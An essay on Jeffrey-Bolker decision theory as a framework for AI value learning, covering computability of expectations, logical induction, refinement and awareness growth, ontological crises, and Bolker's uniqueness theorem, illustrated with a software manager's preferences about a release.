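Demski points out that an agent with this preference only needs an expectation that it can revise from day to day, not a score for the world of endless zeros. For example, it might assign a probability of 1/2^(t+1) to pressing on day t, which is 1/4 for the first day and 1/8 for the second. These probabilities add up to 1/2, and the other 1/2 goes to never pressing. After n days without a press, the chance that it ever presses is 1/(2^n + 1), and the expected value is 20 times this chance, minus 10.

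| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

Pressing is worth 10 on any day, so the agent presses at once. Demski uses the example to show that expectations can be easy to calculate even when the utility function behind them is not computable. He does not offer it as a solution to the procrastination paradox, which depends on what an agent can work out about its own future behavior.

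Kosoy replied that the calculation is easy only because the probabilities are convenient. In her example, someone picks a program at random by tossing a fair coin for each of its digits, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The chance of a press within the first n days, h(n), can be computed by running every possible program for n steps, because a program can read only finitely many digits in that time. The chance that the button is ever pressed is the chance that a random program ever halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω, a number that no program can compute. After n days without a press, the chance of a later one is (Ω − h(n)) / (1 − h(n)). Anyone who could compute that could also compute Ω, so the conditional expectations in Kosoy's example are uncomputable on every day.

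She asks how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the expectations that matter are computable. She also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable case thoroughly before generalizing it.

The agent can avoid the problem in her example by giving up part of Bolker's theory. It could give "someone presses eventually" a probability p that is slightly higher than Ω and easy to compute. All its later expectations are then computable too, with p in place of Ω in the formula, and no finite number of days can contradict it. But "someone presses by day 1", "by day 2" and so on widen toward "someone presses eventually", and Bolker's continuity axiom requires their probabilities to approach the probability of "someone presses eventually". An agent that gives it a higher probability than that limit is reserving some probability for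 a press that happens eventually but not on any day. So replacing worlds with propositions doesn't by itself make an agent's expectations computable. The agent may also have to accept beliefs about the infinite future that don't match its beliefs about each day.

### Being hard to exploit

Demski's preferred version of his view goes beyond Jeffrey and Bolker by changing what coherence means. Traditionally, an agent is coherent if it can't be caught in a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. To avoid every Dutch book, the agent must know all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, note that Savage's ideal person would know the answer to every decidable mathematical question. Bolker's agent is just as unrealistic, since two logically equivalent propositions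 count as one element of the algebra, even if proving them equivalent would take a century.

*Logical Induction* (2016) sets a standard that a computer can meet. Each day a reasoner posts a price for every sentence of a formal language. The price is its degree of belief in the sentence, and a share bought at that price will be worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A separate process keeps proving theorems. Traders, which are programs that must run reasonably fast, buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the theory more briefly, including the theorem that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem-proving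 process.

Demski wants to treat value in the same way. Utility becomes another quantity the agent is uncertain about, and the agent may revise its expectations of utility in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit. This approach drops the utility function and replaces Bolker's axioms with the limit on exploitability.

This partly meets Kosoy's demands, since the propositions are now sentences of a definite language and there is a standard for revising beliefs about them. But the standard is weakest for questions like the one in the button example. Demski says that if waiting brings some real benefit, an agent of this kind could put off pressing forever while always expecting to press later. The agent's optimism can be coherent because logical induction doesn't guarantee true beliefs about questions that no program can decide, such as whether a process ever stops. The agent's builders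 might object strongly, and Demski considers finding feedback that would prevent the mistake to be an alignment problem.

It is also unclear what would settle a bet about value. A proof settles a bet on a theorem, but nothing comparable establishes how good it was that the release shipped. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) extends the approach to an agent that faces one decision after another. The agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose predictions of high rewards come true. The theory takes the rewards as given, so we can use it to judge whether an agent pursues them sensibly, but a value learner is trying to find out what the rewards should be. Kosoy suspected that Demski was relying on logical induction to complete his proposal and thought he had not shown that it could. She still seems to be right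 as far as values are concerned.

### Richness and austerity

In 2025 Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein argued for the same framework without mentioning computability. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* starts from the idea that an agent is part of the physical world she thinks about, and draws two requirements from it. Richness requires a model of the agent to include every proposition she can meaningfully consider, including those about herself. Austerity requires the model to leave out whatever she considers impossible.

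They think Savage's theory fails on both counts, since it leaves out an agent's beliefs about her own acts and requires her to rank every function from states to consequences. One such function yields nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, and she must rank it even if she is sure that the weather can't cause either. An algebra of propositions can leave out this possibility.

The complaint about impossible acts is fair to Savage's own theory but not to every theory in his style. Gaifman and Liu trace much of the trouble to his assumption that for every consequence there is a constant act, one that produces it in every state. In their example, a traveler's flight may be canceled. "Arrived by plane at such a time" is a possible consequence if the flight leaves as usual, but the assumption requires an act that has this consequence, or one exactly as good, even when there is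 no flight. They prove that a more austere theory can make do with two constant acts, provided one is better than the other and we only need to evaluate acts with finitely many consequences. Such acts are enough to represent any decision a person will face.

One commenter on the essay raised a similar objection about richness. The commenter thought that Savage's theory could have it too if we stretch its terms, so that an "action" is whatever the agent ranks and a "state" is whatever else helps to determine the consequence. A state could then include facts about the agent, such as "she takes the umbrella". But Savage's acts are defined in every state, so leaving the umbrella at home must have a consequence even in the state in which she takes it. Stretching the terms therefore adds richness only by adding more impossible combinations, so Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein have the stronger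 argument on this point.

Another commenter objected that possible things can have probability zero. If a constant of physics might have any value in some range, each exact value has probability zero, but one of them must be true. A theory that drops everything with probability zero would therefore drop the truth. The atomless algebra avoids this problem because it contains propositions about ranges of values, however narrow, but none about an exact value. Since nobody can measure a constant exactly, the agent loses nothing she could ever learn. The algebra contains no complete worlds for the same reason. A complete world would have to settle every coin toss that could be added to its description, so its probability would be zero.

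A longer dispute concerned the word "today". A commenter imagined someone who wakes on seven days, each time with no memory of the days before, and picks one of two envelopes. After the first day, the experimenter always puts the money in the envelope she did not pick the day before. If she thinks the two envelopes are equally likely and always takes envelope 1, she wins at most once. If she concludes that the money is usually in envelope 2 and always takes that one, the money is usually in envelope 1. The commenter inferred that "the money is in envelope 1 today" has no sensible probability and is not a proposition. The authors answered that richness only requires including the beliefs an agent does have, and that "today" needs a precise meaning before anyone can say which beliefs are sensible. The puzzle is a problem for any theory of degrees of belief, so it is no reason to prefer Savage.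 But it does suggest that "every proposition she can meaningfully consider" is too vague to build anything from, which was Kosoy's complaint about language.

Strictly austere models have the most trouble with thoughts about what might have been. If the manager is certain that the release shipped last week, such a model leaves out the possibility that it didn't. The authors regard this as an advantage, and suggest that much talk of this kind is really about the future. Someone who chooses one of two rooms and then learns that the other held $100 may say she should have taken the other room. What she learned is useful if she next faces a similar pair of rooms. The authors admit that not every such thought can be read this way. The exceptions matter for a value learner, because a person's regret about something that cannot happen again, such as missing a parent's last days, may reveal more about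 her values than most of her choices do.

### Small worlds

Savage answered the worry about complete worlds by saying that people make decisions in small worlds. In his best-known example, someone is finishing an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to check. There are two states, egg good and egg rotten, and the consequences are things like "a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash". He can assign utilities to all of these consequences without considering physical details such as quarks.

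But washing a saucer is a bigger nuisance on an evening with guests, and losing an egg matters more if the shops are shut. The description mentions neither the guests nor the shops, so the utility of "a five-egg omelette" must already be an average over such things, weighted by how likely they are, which makes it the desirability of a proposition. Small worlds avoid the problem of complete worlds because their consequences behave as Jeffrey's propositions do. Jeffrey adds a requirement that connects one small world with another, so that the omelette has the same value whether the cook is thinking about eggs or about guests. Savage's framework also needs the agent's concepts of states and outcomes to stay fixed, but real agents' concepts change, as Dietrich, an economist at the Paris School of Economics, points out.

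Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, go further and derive the states and outcomes from the agent's preferences. They start with a finite list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the economy will be strong next year, and a finite list of simple actions, such as buying 100 shares of IBM. The agent combines these into programs, such as "if my broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM; otherwise, buy 100 shares of Google." They prove that if her preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, then there are states, outcomes, a probability and a utility function such that she prefers whichever program has the higher expected utility. The states and outcomes are as subjective as the probability and the utility. If she can't compare every pair of programs, the theorem still applies, but it yields a set of probabilities or utilities instead of a single one.

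Since the programs are strings of words, the theory also allows an agent to respond to wording. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as numbers of deaths. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Blume and colleagues treat "90 live" and "10 die" as separate questions, which the agent connects only if her own theory of the world includes their equivalence. A value learner needs something like this, because it will get its evidence in words. If it assumes that two phrasings express one proposition, it will mistake a person's failure to notice that they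 are equivalent for inconsistent values.

This is also the most definite answer so far to Kosoy's question about language, and it comes from a theory that still uses a utility function. Not all proponents of Jeffrey's framework insist on it. London and Mohseni, who chose it for their work on refining one's values, suspect they could have proved similar results in Savage's framework.

### What is left of the utility function

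In Bolker's theory, an agent with a V differs surprisingly little from an agent with a utility function over worlds. Take again the algebra whose propositions are regions of a line segment, and draw a curve above and below the segment. If the desirability of each region is the average height of the curve over it, weighted by probability, Jeffrey's formula holds. Conversely, by the Radon–Nikodym theorem, a standard result about measures, every P and V that Bolker's theorem yields for this algebra come from some such curve. The points of the segment serve as complete worlds, and the curve is a utility function over them. Mathematicians can construct points that serve the same purpose for Bolker's other algebras. So anyone who thinks values are really about worlds can always supply the worlds. But changing the curve's height at any single point, even by a million, would leave every region's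 desirability, and therefore every preference, the same.

An ideal agent's preferences therefore cannot show whether V or the utility function comes first, so the case for V has to rest on what agents and learners can actually do. Consistent with this, Demski later said that his argument had bundled three points together and set up a false dichotomy for illustration. Two of the points are that beliefs and values can each attach directly to events, which is more flexible and closer to how people reason. The third is that an uncomputable utility function seems strange if utility starts with worlds, but natural if an agent starts with coherent expectations and the function is only something that would justify those expectations.

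The two points about events seem right, since no learner will ever get the height of the curve at a point from the manager. But they don't count against Savage's small worlds, whose consequences are also coarse propositions. Savage never held that worlds are physical configurations, which is the easiest tenet to reject. For him, the world is whatever the person is concerned about, and a state is a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. The point about computability is weaker, because whether giving up worlds helps depends on the agent's beliefs. The expectations for the button are simple with Demski's probabilities but impossible to compute with Kosoy's.

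Demski has since become less attached to the framework. In his later essay *Coherent Care*, he takes no strong position on whether to describe an agent in Savage's way or in Jeffrey and Bolker's. He now wants to understand agents whose algebra of propositions changes from moment to moment, which he thinks matters for trust between humans and AI systems. Savage's and Bolker's theorems both assume that the agent has a fixed set of states or propositions.

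## Dividing a proposition into cases, and discovering new cases

A value learner will usually begin with coarse questions, such as how much the software manager wants the release to ship this week, and ask about details later. If she already has those details in mind, Jeffrey's formula guarantees that coherent answers at the two levels fit together. But the formula alone doesn't determine whether or how her earlier answers should change if she discovers some of the details along the way.

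### One value for every division

Let B₁ to Bₙ be mutually incompatible propositions, one of which must be true if A is. Then

V(A) = P(B₁ given A) × V(A and B₁) + … + P(Bₙ given A) × V(A and Bₙ)

and the sum is the same for every such division of A. This property, partition invariance, follows from the fact that weighted values add up over incompatible propositions. The cases "A and B₁" to "A and Bₙ" together make up A, so Q(A) is the sum of the terms P(A and Bᵢ) × V(A and Bᵢ). Dividing both sides by P(A) turns the left side into V(A) and each P(A and Bᵢ) into the conditional probability P(Bᵢ given A). Since Q(A)/P(A) doesn't depend on how anyone divides A, neither does the sum.

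V(R) was 0 in the example with four equally likely cases, because the manager valued a release this week at 2 without a serious bug and −2 with one, and thought the two equally likely. Suppose she also distinguishes shipping by Wednesday from shipping later in the week. An early release is more likely to have the bug, but she likes it much better if it doesn't.

| Case of R | Probability given R | Desirability |
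|---|---|---|
| By Wednesday, no bug | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| By Wednesday, bug | 0.3 | −2 |
| Later, no bug | 0.3 | 1 |
| Later, bug | 0.2 | −2 |

Dividing R by whether there is a bug gives the old numbers again. The two cases without a bug average (0.7 + 0.3) / 0.5 = 2, the two with a bug average −2, and V(R) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. Dividing R by day gives

V(R by Wednesday) = [0.2 × 3.5 + 0.3 × (−2)] / 0.5 = 0.2

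V(R later) = [0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2)] / 0.5 = −0.2

V(R) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* lists partition invariance among the advantages of Jeffrey and Bolker's framework over Savage's. Some formulas that count only an act's causal effects are not partition invariant.

A learner can therefore record V(R) = 0, use it, and add details later without revising that value. It can also calculate some values instead of asking for them. Once it knows that an early release is worth 0.2 and makes up half of R, it can infer that the later release is worth −0.2. If the manager says that the later release is worth 1, her answers average 0.6 instead of 0, so at least one of them has to change, though the arithmetic doesn't show which. People often give answers that are inconsistent in this way, and the same check can be used on a language model's answers.

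### Refining before choosing

If the manager has never thought about the day of the release, her 0 was not an average of separate opinions about early and late releases. When the distinction occurs to her, her values for the two cases must average to her value for R, but she could achieve that by changing her value for R. The axioms relate her attitudes to one another at a single time, so they don't determine whether she should keep the 0.

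London and Mohseni proposed a principle for such discoveries in November 2025. In their model, a refinement takes one of a person's available acts, A, and splits it into two variants, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", which she can then choose separately. She doesn't know in advance which distinction she will find, but she has beliefs about how the refinement might turn out. Call the values of the two variants u₁ and u₂, and let q be the probability that doing A means doing the first variant. The reflection principle requires that

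V(A) now = the expected value of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂

An act's current desirability equals its expected desirability after refinement. Suppose A is the best act an agent currently knows of, and she thinks there is some chance that its variants differ in value. London and Mohseni prove that the expected value of her best act after refinement is then strictly higher than V(A).

For example, the manager's best plan for the week is to have her team test the release, which she values at 5. She thinks that if she reflects on the plan, she is equally likely to find two ways of testing worth 5 each or two that differ a lot, say testing the backups, worth 8, and testing the installer, worth 2. If she orders "testing" without reflecting, the team is equally likely to do either, so the plan is worth 5 on average in both cases, which agrees with her current value. But if she refines the plan first,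 she can choose the backups in the second case, so her best option has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5.

The proof uses the fact that the larger of u₁ and u₂ is at least as large as any weighted average of them, and strictly larger if they differ and both have positive weight. The expected value of the larger therefore exceeds the expected average, which equals V(A) by the reflection principle. London and Mohseni compare this result with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence about the world never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. The difference is that their agent gains new acts to choose from, instead of only choosing better among the acts it already had.

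### When refining pays

The manager must be able to choose between the variants. "It ships with a bug" and "it ships without one" differ greatly in value, but she can't order the version without the bug, so she can't choose between them. London and Mohseni's definition of refinement requires this ability to choose, and they note that an agent can often distinguish more than she can control.

Distinctions she can't control can still help her by changing her mind about the whole plan. Suppose her next best plan is worth 4, and reflection is equally likely to show that all testing is worth 7 or that all of it is worth 3. She will test in the first case and switch in the second, for an expected value of 5.5. This is the ordinary benefit of information, and London and Mohseni's theorem doesn't depend on it.

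The gain also depends on when the team would notice the better kind of testing. The value of 5 is based on the assumption that, without refinement, the team would be equally likely to do either kind. If the team would notice the better kind as soon as it started work, then ordering "testing" would nearly always lead to the outcome worth 8 when there is one. The plan would already be worth almost 6.5, and thinking ahead would add very little. The theorem guarantees a gain, but it may be tiny for people who work out details as they go.

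The proof depends most on the reflection principle. The manager might value testing at 5 but expect reflection to lower this to an average of 3, with an even chance of finding either one variant worth 6 and one worth 0, or two variants worth 3. The expected value of the best variant is then 4.5, which is less than 5. London and Mohseni would reply that if she expects clearer thinking to show that testing is worth 3, she should value it at 3 now, and refinement would then raise her expectation from 3 to 4.5. This reply is convincing only if clearer thinking is what changes her valuation, rather than fatigue or a persuasive colleague.

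The numbers must also be on the same scale before and after refinement to be comparable. The usual convention of assigning desirability 0 to the certain proposition could change the scale. Once the manager expects to choose the better kind of testing, her overall prospects improve, and resetting the zero would subtract some of that improvement from the new numbers.

Reflection also takes time. London and Mohseni consider a series of refinements that each carry the same penalty, and assume that each expected gain is smaller than the last, shrinking toward zero. It is then best to continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the penalty. In the testing example the gain is 1.5, so she should refine if the penalty is less than that. But gains don't always shrink, since a distinction worth only 0.2 by itself might make possible a further one worth 1.5. If each carries a penalty of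 0.5, a manager who considers only the next step stops at once, although taking both steps would bring her a net gain of 0.7. London and Mohseni's advice to "refine, then maximize" is therefore sound when the penalty for thinking is small, but not in general.

Refinement can also help when values or people conflict. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a variant of one act that is better on both counts, so she doesn't have to weigh one against the other. In bargaining, London and Mohseni argue that both sides can expect to gain if they may turn out to care about different parts of what they are dividing, such as the seeds and the rind of an orange. Their proof assumes that neither side can lose when more agreements become possible, but this isn't always true of the Nash bargaining solution, which they use.

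### Which old opinions should survive

London and Mohseni's principle constrains only the average of the values the manager expects she might later assign. She may end up valuing testing at 7 or at 3, so long as the possibilities average 5, weighted by their probability. A stricter rule would require her to keep her old opinions unchanged.

Bradley, who wants a decision theory for people who aren't aware of every possibility, argues that becoming aware of a new possibility should never change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, illustrates this rule with tomorrow's weather. If you give cold, cloudy weather a probability of 0.2 and then realize that the air might be humid or not, you should keep the 0.2 and divide it between the humid and less humid cases. If you instead think of mist, which you had left out and which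 is incompatible with all the old possibilities, the change is known as expansion. You have to give mist some probability, but the old possibilities should keep their proportions, so if cold rain was four times as probable as cold snow, it still should be.

Bradley's rule seems unreasonable when the new distinction is itself evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, imagine someone deciding whether to see a foreign film that could be a thriller or a comedy. She then realizes that the difficulty of the language will affect how much she enjoys it. She knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. This is a pure refinement, and her change of mind is reasonable, but it breaks the rule.

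Two of Mahtani's examples raise a deeper problem. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give each of them a 0.5 probability of being the singer. You treat "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" as equivalent. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If these two propositions keep their old proportions, they stay equally probable, so the other tenant gets probability zero. A more natural response is to take some probability from both Bob and the landlord for the other tenant, which makes it more likely that a tenant is singing than that the landlord is.

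In Mahtani's other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you think that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The structure is the same, with heads in place of the landlord and the lion in place of Bob, but now heads should stay at 0.5, and the probability of Stonehenge should come only from that of the lion. No rule based only on how the old and new propositions overlap can give the right answer in both cases, because the answer here depends on your knowledge that the coin is fair.

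Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for which opinions must survive a growth in awareness, but they think there is one for what to expect beforehand. If you predict that your only change will be becoming aware of more, your current probability for a proposition should equal the probability you expect to have later. Suppose you give sunshine and cloud 0.4 each and leave 0.2 for a kind of weather you can't bring to mind. You think that once you identify it, you are equally likely to give sunshine 0.6 and cloud 0.2, or the reverse. Your expected probabilities are still 0.4 each, as they should be, although you are certain to break Bradley's rule.

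Their main argument is that you have no reason to disagree with someone who is just like you except that they are aware of more. They also show that violating the principle exposes you to a Dutch book.

Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar principle for preferences, that you shouldn't predict that greater awareness alone will reverse your ranking of two acts. Suppose you prefer going to the beach to staying at home, but expect to prefer staying at home once you have thought of the missing weather. You should then be willing to pay now to rule out staying at home, even though this would stop you from acting on a better understanding. They exclude experiences that change a person's values so deeply that she is no longer, in a sense, the same person.

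These principles suit a value learner better than Bradley's rule, because a learner that treated every earlier answer as fixed would reject reasonable second thoughts. They also give people a test for the learner's influence. If the manager expects that an hour of its questions will make her keener on early releases, she should either be keener now or suspect that the questions do more than point out distinctions. The learner, however, may know from talking to other managers that early releases usually lose their appeal when people consider support costs. The manager, who has never thought of support costs, violates no principle by failing to expect this, and the learner can tell her about them.

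### Room for what nobody has named

Whether mist is an expansion or a refinement depends on whether the algebra already had a proposition that covered it. If someone's algebra contains only the film genres she can name, comedy and thriller, then she must be certain that the film is one of the two. De Canson points out in *On Algebra Relativisation* that she should then be willing to bet her life on it, which is absurd, since she can believe there are other genres without being able to name one. De Canson wants the algebra to cover everything the person takes to be possible, including a catch-all proposition such as "it belongs to some other genre". Discovering drama then splits the catch-all, so growth in awareness is always refinement.

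Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of "all the other ways the world might be", and they include a catch-all only when a person suspects that she has left something out. De Canson's position is safer for a value learner, because someone who lists three outcomes for a release hasn't said that nothing else can happen. A learner that took her list as complete might approve a plan that is excellent in those three outcomes but ruinous in one she didn't list.

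A catch-all needs a desirability too. Steele and Stefánsson think that people can supply a rough one from experience. A policymaker considering whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight might judge that the unforeseen effects of major technologies have mostly been bad. Her preferences can reveal this judgment. Suppose that, averaged over the effects she can name, going ahead is worth 3 and holding off is worth 2. She gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 either way, and values it at −20 if she goes ahead and 0 if she doesn't. Then

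V(going ahead) = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−20) = 0.7

V(holding off) = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

She prefers to go ahead if she assumes she has thought of everything, but without that assumption she prefers to hold off. A learner that asks for her preference both with and without the assumption can find out that she fears something she can't describe. If it asked only about named effects, it would wrongly conclude that she prefers to go ahead.

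### When old propositions break up

Some changes in a person's or a machine's picture of the world don't divide the old propositions neatly into cases. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* gives a small example, in which a robot believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

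The essay's method is to search for two probabilistic translations, one from the new places to the old and one back. A good pair lets the robot predict the result of a move in either model by translating its position into the other model, making the move there and translating back. A translated position should also predict the same sights as the original. A program searched for the pair with the smallest total error, and its best result in ten runs matched each end with the corresponding end. The new second place became the old second, and the new fourth became the old third. The new middle place became the old second or third, each with a probability of about one half. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, which is the desired result.

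This works because the goal was an end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand in the second of the four places, the same translation would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about 0.5. No combination of the five places makes up "the second of four", so the change from four places to five is not a refinement. The 0.5 comes from a search for similar predictions, not from what the robot wanted.

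Partition invariance covers a change of ontology if the old and new propositions can be true together, as "the patient recovers" and a description of the patient's molecules can. Each proposition then divides the other into cases. The value of a molecular description M is the average of V(M and recovery) and V(M and no recovery), weighted by their probabilities given M. The essay's method would replace these two values with the old ones, V(recovery) and V(no recovery), which assumes that M reveals nothing else worth caring about. That assumption is false if M implies that the patient has recovered but will be in pain for years.

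If the old propositions turn out to be false, the robot has nothing left to average. Once it is certain that the corridor has five places, every proposition about a four-place corridor has probability zero, and Bolker's theory removes it from the algebra along with its value. The robot has to replace its old values, but the theory gives no rule for doing so. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for changes of model that leave old concepts or goals without a clear meaning.

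The most likely problem for a value learner is more ordinary and resembles Mahtani's coin example. Suppose the manager assumes that a release works exactly when it passes the tests. She treats these as one proposition, and the learner records its value as 3. Then her team discovers that a release can pass the tests and still not work. She now has two propositions, and the record doesn't show which one the 3 belongs to. If the learner assigns it to passing the tests, an AI system could score 3 with a broken release. Partition invariance can't determine which assignment is right, because her earlier answer is compatible with both.

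Mahtani thinks that a model of growing awareness should include a person's dispositions toward propositions she hasn't yet considered. The manager has such a disposition, because if anyone had asked her, she would have said that she wanted a release that works. So the learner should record how she worded each answer and what she was taking for granted, and ask her again when a case arises in which only one of the two propositions is true.

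## Why preferences over propositions do not fix probabilities or values

Even if a learner knew how the software manager ranks every proposition, and exactly what each of her answers meant, it couldn't tell whether she thinks a serious bug has an even chance or a much lower one. If she thinks the bug is less likely, she must also think it is worse, and the two differences cancel out in every comparison she makes. Bolker worked out exactly how far probabilities and values can change together without changing the preferences.

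### The uniqueness theorem

Suppose P and Q represent someone's ranking of a complete, atomless algebra, so that desirability is V = Q/P, and suppose that she prefers some propositions to others. Let P' be another probability measure and Q' another signed measure. According to Bolker's uniqueness theorem, which Broome states in full, P' and Q' represent the same ranking if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

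P' = cQ + dP

Q' = aQ + bP

and the following conditions hold:

- ad − bc is greater than 0.
- cQ(A) + dP(A) is greater than 0 for every possible proposition A.
- cQ(T) + d = 1, where T is the certain proposition.

The second and third conditions make P' a proper probability, positive for everything possible and equal to 1 for the certain proposition. Dividing Q' by P' gives the new desirability, V' = (aV + b)/(cV + d), which mathematicians call a fractional linear transformation of V. The first condition keeps the ranking from turning upside down, because for any two propositions A and B

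V'(A) − V'(B) = (ad − bc) × [V(A) − V(B)] / ([cV(A) + d] × [cV(B) + d])

Both factors in the denominator are positive, so V'(A) exceeds V'(B) exactly when V(A) exceeds V(B).

No other pair represents the ranking, though this is less obvious. Take a level x between the best and the worst propositions. The sign of Bolker's jeffrey function, xP − Q, shows whether a proposition ranks above or below that level. Any other pair that represents the ranking must give a measure x'P' − Q' with the same sign for every proposition. In an atomless algebra, two such measures must be proportional, because we can always cut pieces from above and below the level whose values on one measure cancel, and their values on the other measure must then cancel too. Two different levels give two equations, which we can solve to write P' and Q' as linear combinations of P and Q.

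The theorem becomes simpler if the certain proposition has desirability 0 on both scales. Then b = 0 and d = 1, and

P'(A) = P(A) × [1 + cV(A)]

V'(A) = aV(A) / [1 + cV(A)]

where a is positive and c is any number that keeps 1 + cV(A) positive throughout the algebra. The number a only sets the unit of desirability, as in other theories. The number c is peculiar to Jeffrey's theory. When c is positive, good news becomes more probable and bad news less probable, and desirabilities change to compensate.

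Most expected utility theories measure utility on a linear scale, on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. In Jeffrey's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, the permitted changes apply to probability and utility as a pair. London and Mohseni, in a footnote, allow only a linear change of V and a rescaling of P. That covers only the case c = 0, and a small example shows that there are others.

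### The release and the bug, with other numbers

In the first example, R was "the release ships this week", B was "it contains a serious bug", and the manager thought the four combinations equally likely. The table shows how her numbers change when c = 1/4 and a = 1.

| Case | P | V | 1 + V/4 | P' | V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and not-B | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| not-R and not-B | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.3125 | 0.8 |
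| not-R and B | 0.25 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | −1.33 |
| R and B | 0.25 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4 |

The new probabilities add up to 1, and the ranking of propositions is unchanged. But the probability of a bug has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1875 + 0.125 = 0.3125, and its desirability has fallen from −1.5 to −2.4. A manager with the original numbers thinks a bug is as likely as not and minds it moderately, while a manager with the new ones thinks a bug is less likely but would mind it more.

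The new numbers also change the connection between shipping and bugs. With the old numbers, R and B were independent, since the chance of a bug was 0.5 whether or not the release shipped. With the new ones, it is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25 if the release ships and 0.1875/0.5 = 0.375 if it doesn't, so shipping is now evidence against a bug. Savage's theory works properly only if the states are independent of the decision-maker's acts. We can't tell from the manager's ranking of propositions whether she thinks the bug is such a state.

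The desirabilities of the four cases range from −2 to 2, so 1 + cV stays positive as long as c is strictly between −1/2 and 1/2. The new probability of a bug is 0.5 × (1 − 1.5c), which can therefore take any value strictly between 1/8 and 7/8.

Fixing the unit of desirability as well as its zero does not remove the freedom. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) shows this by stating the theorem with a = 1 + c, so that anything with desirability 1 keeps it. In the example, a becomes 1.25 and the new values become 1.67, 1, −1.67 and −5. The certain proposition is still worth 0 and a clean but late release is still worth 1, but the probability of a bug is again 0.3125.

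These figures assume that each case splits endlessly into smaller ones of the same desirability. If the manager could rank only the 15 possible propositions made from the four cases, even more combinations of probabilities and desirabilities would fit her ranking. For instance, changing only 2 and −2 to 2.1 and −2.1 would keep those propositions in the same order, even though the change is not a fractional linear transformation. Bolker's theorem therefore describes which combinations still fit given unlimited data of this kind, and more would fit the data from a real survey.

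### Rare disasters and unbounded preferences

Dividing the cases more finely can reduce the freedom if it reveals an extreme case. Suppose the manager notices that a shipped bug might destroy her customers' data, and gives this a probability of 0.01 and a desirability of −10. The other ways of shipping a bug then have a probability of 0.24 and a desirability of −1.67, so the average desirability of shipping a bug is still −2.

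Now c must be less than 1/10, and the probability of a bug cannot be lower than 0.425. The disaster's probability and desirability remain very uncertain, however. With c = 0.09 and a = 1, its probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and its desirability from −10 to −100. No other case in the division changes in probability or desirability by as much as a fifth. Two managers can therefore rank every proposition alike even if one gives the disaster a chance of one in a hundred and the other gives it one in a thousand but considers it ten times as bad. A learner given only the ranking cannot tell which of these views a manager holds, which is awkward if it is supposed to prevent disasters.

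If the manager's desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, any c other than 0 would make some probability negative, so P would be unique and V would be settled apart from its unit. A limit on just one side is enough to allow some nonzero c, and so other choices of P and V. Broome points out that a V with only a lower limit can always be turned into a V with both limits, so having no upper limit need not mean that anything is extraordinarily good. He also finds it unclear what is special about the preferences of someone whose V is unlimited in both directions. Such a person can have no best or worst proposition, but the same is true of some people whose V is limited.

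Joyce doubts that rational people have unlimited preferences, because of the St. Petersburg paradox. If there were prizes of every size, a gamble could double the prize each time it halved the probability, and its expected value would be infinite. Other theories exclude unlimited utilities for this reason, but Broome explains that Jeffrey's theory doesn't have to, since it doesn't use artificial gambles. If Joyce is right, though, the exception in Bolker's theorem doesn't help much with rational people.

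### What a ranking settles

A learner can still infer how much each case contributes to the manager's overall prospects, though it can't divide that contribution into a probability and a desirability. On scales that give the certain proposition desirability 0, the weighted values Q change only by the factor a, so their ratios stay the same. In the example, the weighted values are 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5 with either set of numbers.

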